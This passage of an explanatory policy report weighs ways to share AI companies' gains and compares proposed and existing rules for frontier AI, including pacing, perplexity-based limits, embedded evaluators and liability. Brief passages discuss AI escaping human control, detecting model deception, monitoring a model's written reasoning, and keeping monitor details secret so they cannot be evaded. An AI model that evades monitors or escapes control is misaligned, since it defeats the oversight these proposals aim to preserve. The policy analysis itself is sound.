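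Nothing suggests that Anthropic's founders plan to do the same. They could remove the doubt by transferring the shares now to independent charities, with a schedule for spending the money. They would still choose the causes, as anyone may with their own money, but $129 billion is enough to influence what researchers across whole fields work on.

### Taxes and public funds

Once a legislature has passed a tax, that tax is much more certain than any of the private promises. The government does not need a company's consent to tax it, and can send inspectors and impose penalties if the company does not pay.

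In his June essay, Amodei proposed economic policies that would become more ambitious as AI replaced more workers. Governments would first improve their statistics on job losses. They could then pay employers to keep staff, fund training and offer wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would support a universal basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own.

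Amodei would pay more under either tax, which makes the proposal more credible. But he gives no tax rates, and he supports income payments only if job losses are large and lasting. Anthropic has committed $200 million, about 0.01% of its value on its first day of trading, to studying such policies rather than to income payments.

What a government taxes matters as much as the rate. A tax on the use of AI would raise money immediately, while a tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI now. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes (2026), so a 2% tax on sales would raise about $1 billion a year if customers bought as much as before. But the company could pass much of the tax on to its customers, including small businesses that make no extraordinary profits from AI.

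The United States has tried to tax a windfall before, in 1980, when higher oil prices had greatly increased oil companies' earnings. Government analysts expected the tax to raise $393 billion. By 1988 it had raised about $79 billion, according to Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'*. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the government was only about $40 billion better off. The tax also cut American oil production by 3% to 6% and increased imports.

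AI companies could similarly move some of their computing abroad. A government would be unwise to promise people an income based on a forecast of AI profits. However, people who think AI companies are racing too fast might welcome a small fall in AI production, whereas with oil such a fall was a pure loss.

The public could own part of AI companies instead of taxing them. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy shares in these companies, pay dividends to everyone and let people vote on how the fund votes its shares. This would begin to work immediately and give people some control as well as money.

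However, a public fund would need about $300 billion to buy a tenth of both OpenAI and Anthropic at their November valuations, or nearly 1% of a year's American GDP. If the shares then tripled in value, the fund would gain $600 billion, roughly $1,750 for each American. The fund would also get little control, since the founders and the trust keep most of the power at Anthropic however many shares the public owns. A government could demand the shares without paying, but it would face lawsuits and accusations of expropriation.

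The $488 billion a year in the 2019 example would come to about $49 each in a world of ten billion people. That would be useful to someone in extreme poverty but would not replace an American wage. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that preventing malaria did more good per dollar than giving people cash. A tax on AI companies, by contrast, would mainly help citizens of the countries where the companies are based, while poorer countries might lose the factory jobs that helped others to grow rich.

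### Can access be a way to share the gains?

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told the Associated Press that people tend to look at how OpenAI spends its wealth. He thinks it is equally important whether its product serves humanity. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion people use it free of charge, far more than any grant programme reaches.

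But free access is a business decision that OpenAI can reverse. A duty to provide access would need a law or a contract. Amodei proposes a law giving anyone who faces legal or regulatory action by the government the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. People could enforce that right in court, as they can their right to a lawyer.

Companies have instead given some users access to the most dangerous abilities before others. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos let selected partners repair their software first. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is offering a cybersecurity model through an Amazon service, with up to $25 million in credits for its use, and that the bank JPMorgan Chase is already using such models to find weaknesses. Early access helps everyone who depends on the repaired systems. But the AI company decides who counts as a defender, and it can notice and check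 a giant bank more easily than a rural hospital or a water company in a poor country.

Wider access conflicts with safety because attackers get access too. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to try to cause mass deaths. A programme with 10,000 users would probably include no such person, even without checks. ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1,200 such people. Filters can stop many of them, but OpenAI usually knows very little about someone with a free account.

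The conflict is sharpest in biology, where Amodei also expects the greatest humanitarian benefits. A filter strict enough to stop someone from making a pathogen can also block a scientist working on a vaccine. The company can exempt scientists it has vetted, but a well-known American university can prove its credentials much more easily than a small laboratory in Malawi. A public body that vetted researchers in every country on behalf of all the companies could help.

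Poorer countries may also have to meet political conditions to get access. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares the benefits of AI, for example by approving new medicines together, and that other countries have more and more reason to join. Countries that join could get treatments sooner, but part of the benefit would depend on a country's foreign policy, which its poorest citizens do not control.

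Publishing safety research is one of the easiest ways to share the gains. If a company publishes a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other company can use it, and the first company loses only a small advantage. Some details need to stay private, such as exactly what a monitoring system looks for, because people could use them to evade detection. Publishing a model's trained parameters gives people the widest access, but it is much riskier because the company can never withdraw that access.

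### How do the designs compare?

| Design | Possible size | How certain is it? | When does it pay? | Who chooses the spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | $251 billion on a profit of $2.4 trillion | Binding if signed, but no frontier company is known to have signed | Only after enormous profits | Whoever the contract names |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | It owns the shares, but has no minimum rate of spending | Now, but slowly | Its board |
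| Anthropic founders' pledge | About $129 billion | Mostly depends on the founders' word | No public deadline | The founders |
| Tax on AI profits | Depends on the rate and the profits | High, once it is law | When the companies make profits | Elected government |
| Tax on AI use | About $1 billion a year from 2% of OpenAI's revenue | High, once it is law | Almost immediately | Elected government |
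| Public wealth fund | $300 billion for a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic | High once it owns shares, but their value can fall | When it pays dividends or sells shares | Government or citizens |
| Wider access | Large but hard to measure | Low, unless the law requires it | Now | The company chooses the users |

The two largest private sums depend on share prices, so they would grow if AI made these companies extremely profitable. Job losses might also be greatest then, so it makes sense to hold shares for the public's benefit. But if AI destroyed many jobs while competition kept profits low, customers would get most of the gains. The Foundation and the founders would then have little to give, a windfall clause would raise little, and only a broader tax could collect some of those gains.

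### Should companies and founders choose how to share?

Critics of philanthropy object that a few unelected people would decide which diseases, countries and workers deserve help. The objection is strong when the sums are in the hundreds of billions. Unlike most rich donors, who earned their money without endangering the public, frontier AI companies impose a risk on everyone and would then choose how to compensate people for it.

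The companies' best reply is that governments may act too late. Amodei says that AI can advance from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a company with windfall profits could spend some of them lobbying against a tax, so it's better to get a commitment while the company is still weak.

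That is a good reason to make commitments early, but not a reason for the companies to control the spending. A company could sign a windfall clause today and name a recipient whose board it does not appoint. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an adequate tax replace the clause later, and suggest that an independent body judge whether a tax is adequate. The OpenAI Foundation could adopt a 5% minimum, and Anthropic's founders could transfer their shares, without waiting for Congress.

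The case for private giving is strongest when the money goes abroad, because governments rarely spend much of their tax revenue on people in other countries. The case is weaker for compensating workers in rich countries, whose governments can tax the companies and already run unemployment and pension systems.

Voluntary giving can also make a tax less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the danger that a windfall clause would give its signatories political cover to behave badly in other ways. A company's lobbying is therefore a useful test of its generosity. If it donates $1 billion but successfully lobbies against a tax that would have cost it $10 billion, the public is $9 billion worse off.

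## Should common rules replace each company's own judgement?

Several American states and the European Union already have laws on frontier AI. The American laws mostly let each company choose its own safety rules, but require it to publish and follow them. The proposals that Dario Amodei and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 would take some of those choices away from the company.

### What the law already requires

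California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

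SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A company could therefore comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

New York came closer to setting a standard. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and largely followed California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois's SB 315,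 which became law in 2026, as a transparency measure like California's and New York's.

A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI also has a second framework for legal purposes. Regulators can hold the companies to those documents, while the better-known policies remain easier to change.

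The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter says a company must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level.

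The company still makes the first judgement, but the Commission can challenge it. The Commission can run its own tests on the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the act. The Commission's powers are clearest for models on sale in Europe, and much less clear for a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories.

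The EU also requires companies to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these include serious cybersecurity breaches affecting the model or its physical infrastructure. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

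### What Amodei wants Congress to do

Anthropic supported the three state laws, but in June 2026 Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. The company published a detailed proposal called the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each repeated violation.

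Amodei's September essay asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, and then asked democratic governments, and eventually authoritarian ones, to coordinate the pace of AI. On 30 November he turned this into principles for an American law, which Mynavi News summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
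2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test the models. The authorities can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access to each company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a certain level of ability must meet matching standards for safety and security. If it does not, the authorities can stop its training or use.

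Anthropic had long asked for risk assessments of models on sale. The new principles apply from a much earlier stage, the one at which the Hugging Face incident happened.

The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating. Each generation of AI would have to wait before it could help build the next, which would slow development much more once AI, rather than people, sets the pace. If AI became so good at research that a company could build a new generation every 30 days, the company would produce 12 a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and reduce that number to three. If a generation takes 180 days to build, the same wait reduces the number only from two a year to about 1.4.

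This example assumes that all work stops during the wait, but researchers could carry on with the previous model. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which makes a model "much more capable" than the one before. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor, though somebody would still have to measure the difference.

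### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* for OpenAI. They argue that even an AI with exactly the right goals could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards.

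They suggest measuring progress towards a limit using perplexity combined with other tests. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the tokens that actually follow, and a lower score is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

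Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published some of the company's scores on 22 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports them. The last column below converts them into probabilities, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
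| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Companies keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same chips. A limit on computing power misses these gains, but a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, captures those made in the first stage of training. Companies can also track perplexity while a model trains and stop before it crosses the limit.

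But the score covers only that first stage. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI made its models much more useful by training them further after the first stage and having them reason before they answer. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress, and a company close to the limit could keep improving its models in the same way.

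The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company splits a file into 300 tokens and its model scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 228. A rival splits the same file into 250 longer tokens, each harder to guess. If the rival's model predicts the whole file equally well, it scores 228/250, or 0.91. The scores of two equally good models would then differ by as much as those of GPT-4 and the model that solved open mathematics problems.

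Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the choice of text matters too. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A rival that trained on different material might also score badly on OpenAI's code without being less capable. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

A score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. Small language models were better than people at guessing the next token years ago, long before they could do most human work. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at a score of 0.76, so nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent. Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he proposed no first limit or date.

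He did propose that companies could cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that a model writes down. This part of the plan could work with a different measure. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing the scores, which show competitors how far it has got. According to *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, from Hindustan Times, no comparable figures are available from other labs.

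### Could the companies simply agree?

OpenAI's essay describes shared standards but does not give governments a particular role. The Spanish-language article *OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people*, from Diario TI, points out that the essay also does not say who would check that companies obey or what the penalty would be if they did not. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body. Such a body could give every company the same test, which would make their scores easier to compare. It could restrain a reckless company only if that company had to join and obey.

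The existing agreement does not solve this problem either. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. But the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

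| Rule or proposal | Who sets the limit? | Who checks? | What happens if a company breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The state | A fine of up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | The company, but the Commission can challenge it | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | The company | An evaluator that the company chooses | No legal penalty |
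| OpenAI's November proposal | The labs together | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's November proposal | The law and an agency | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency can block the model |

An agreement on speed could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are especially hostile to those that limit what companies sell. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release stronger models for six months, their customers would miss out on better products and any price cuts that came with them. Customers who proved that an illegal agreement had harmed them could claim three times their losses.

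Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not overrule Congress.

Companies face less antitrust risk when they publish safety research, lobby together for a law, or agree on how to measure a danger while each decides alone what to do about it. The risk grows when they agree on a ceiling or a release date. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were already advising companies on these risks in November, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

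David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's AI adviser, argues that any company that wants to slow down is free to do so now. A single company can, as Anthropic showed by delaying its next training run. But the race models show why one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to create that rule themselves. Congress could remove this obstacle by imposing a limit itself or by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law. A public body would need to supervise any exemption, since companies could also use safety meetings to fix prices.

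### How have the companies kept their promise on evaluators?

Any common rule depends on someone outside the company knowing what happens inside it. The details of the September promises on embedded evaluators proved difficult to work out. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from CNA, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

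On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The six are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's French article *Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has separated the team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

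Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly disagree with a removal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

This is more access than any outsider had before, but slightly less than an employee has. It excludes the model designs, which could matter because a change in design can affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning.

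Anthropic compares giving outside researchers employee-level access to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic gives an NGO employee access* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that the comparison works against the company because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 880 employees for each of the six, and some 5,000 AI agents at work on its main platform.

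A more basic difference is that bank supervisors work for the state and can enter a bank without its consent, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Experts told Reuters they worry about reviewers' independence because the companies choose them. Two California bills that Lehane endorsed for OpenAI in September were meant to address this, one by designating qualified assessors and the other by setting independence rules for auditors. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory for every frontier company, including those that have made no commitments.

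### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump is concerned that American limits would hand the lead to China, which might use the most powerful systems for war or repression. Beijing showed no interest in joining a slowdown. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

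The objection is serious because the American lead is small. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker, and the best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by the full 90 days, and China did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations.

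Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to stay ahead, above all by keeping advanced chips from China and protecting its models from theft. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing the parameters of American models. If so, building models faster helps both countries. A law requiring companies to improve their security before training stronger models would slow the companies down and protect the American lead.

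Among Amodei's five principles, the argument from China is also much weaker against reporting incidents and admitting evaluators, which take a company little time, than against a long wait that binds only American companies. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he and Trump agree that the lead matters but disagree about how much caution it allows. In November Amodei also welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

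### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of wanting rules that slow his competitors, enforced by a network of evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argues that, across the industry, rules that only companies with large legal teams can meet let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

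Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers, and Lehane also wants rules for only a handful of laboratories. That protects a start-up until it nears the frontier, when it would face the same costs as companies a hundred times its size. A slow or expensive licensing process would therefore help the leading companies.

A limit on capability has the opposite effect, because companies that are behind can catch up while the leaders are held at the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most from it, which makes it harder to explain their support as pure self-interest. The charge about evaluators also goes too far, since Amodei's plan would let government agencies do the testing. But the charge is partly right, because few people have the skills for this work and many of them know each other. A law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and bar them from holding shares in companies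 they assess.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but not at all about how to ensure the same of the officials with the power to stop it. A government could use that power against a company whose politics it disliked, or to favour a friend. Amodei would require a defined administrative procedure. Written reasons, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would also help, although judges tend to defer to the government when it cites national security.

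Regulators can also be too weak. Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve every type of aircraft before it carries passengers. American aviation is very safe, but the agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend even more on companies' knowledge, because the technology changes faster and the best engineers earn far more than the government pays.

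These are better reasons to limit the regulator's powers carefully than to leave the power with the companies, whose chief executives can already release a model without giving the public written reasons or a right of appeal.

### Is pacing too little?

Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. On the day he published his principles, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw such AI.

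They argue that tests and waiting periods do not help if nobody knows how to control the system at the end of the process. A 90-day wait would not be enough if that problem took 20 years to solve. Amodei's fifth principle could in theory stop development until the problem was solved, but only if the law set a high enough standard, and he has not said what the standard should be.

Mowshowitz thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of a risk-assessment law, and that a duty to test models would change little unless failure had consequences, because the major laboratories already test theirs. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined.

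Amodei argues against a ban on the grounds that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI will bring great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. Whether stopping is feasible depends on other countries and could change, while his claim that it is undesirable depends on his confidence in methods that METR found poorly supported when it reviewed his own company.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed. This definition narrows the gap between the two sides, because it makes a ban a form of pacing that sets no date for development. The two sides then disagree about what evidence would allow the next step.

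### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that Amodei opposed the ban because it would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal those laws by executive order.

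The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants a trade in which Congress adopts the main state rules as national law and then stops states from passing their own, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company trains a model once for the whole country, so 50 different tests would add cost without much safety benefit. California's rules also affect people in Texas who never voted for them.

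Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Congress may take years to update a law, while the technology changes every few months. A weak national law that blocked stronger state ones could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

A company can usually obey several safety laws by following the strictest, although duplicate paperwork is a nuisance. The laws conflict only if one state requires what another forbids. Congress could therefore let a federal test replace state tests for the same danger if it is at least as strict, and let states regulate dangers it does not cover. In June, Anthropic proposed something similar, with state rules staying in place until Congress matched them.

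### Why not leave it to the courts?

People harmed by an AI system can already sue its maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. Liability has advantages over regulation because officials don't have to predict which precautions will work, and a company that finds a cheaper way to be safe keeps the savings.

Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, its owners have no financial reason to care about the rest, and insurers may be unable to cover it. Insurers also have no record of past AI disasters to base prices on.

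Responsibility can also be hard to prove. If an attacker used three different models to design a pathogen, the victims would struggle to show which one provided the crucial help. A company that released its model's parameters could argue that somebody else had removed the safeguards. Lawsuits also offer no remedy for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

Some changes to liability law would help. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts charge companies extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for part of the larger risk while they still can. The United States makes the owners of nuclear power stations buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, and caps what they owe. A similar fund for AI would compensate more victims. But a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which is one reason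 nuclear stations also need a licence.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. This would cost his own company money in some cases. It also guards against a weakness in any fixed rule, since a company may notice a danger that the regulator never thought of.

### What could pass in 2027?

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined the calls for a law. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats out of 435 in the House and 56 out of 100 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to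 40 in the House.

Public opinion would help common rules pass. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. But voters who support safety rules in general can still disagree about a particular agency with the power to halt a company's research.

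Wiblin sees signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and keeping advanced chips from China. Congress could also attach such measures to bills that the president needs to sign. A law creating the power to block a training run would do most to replace the companies' own judgement, but it would be much harder to pass over a veto.
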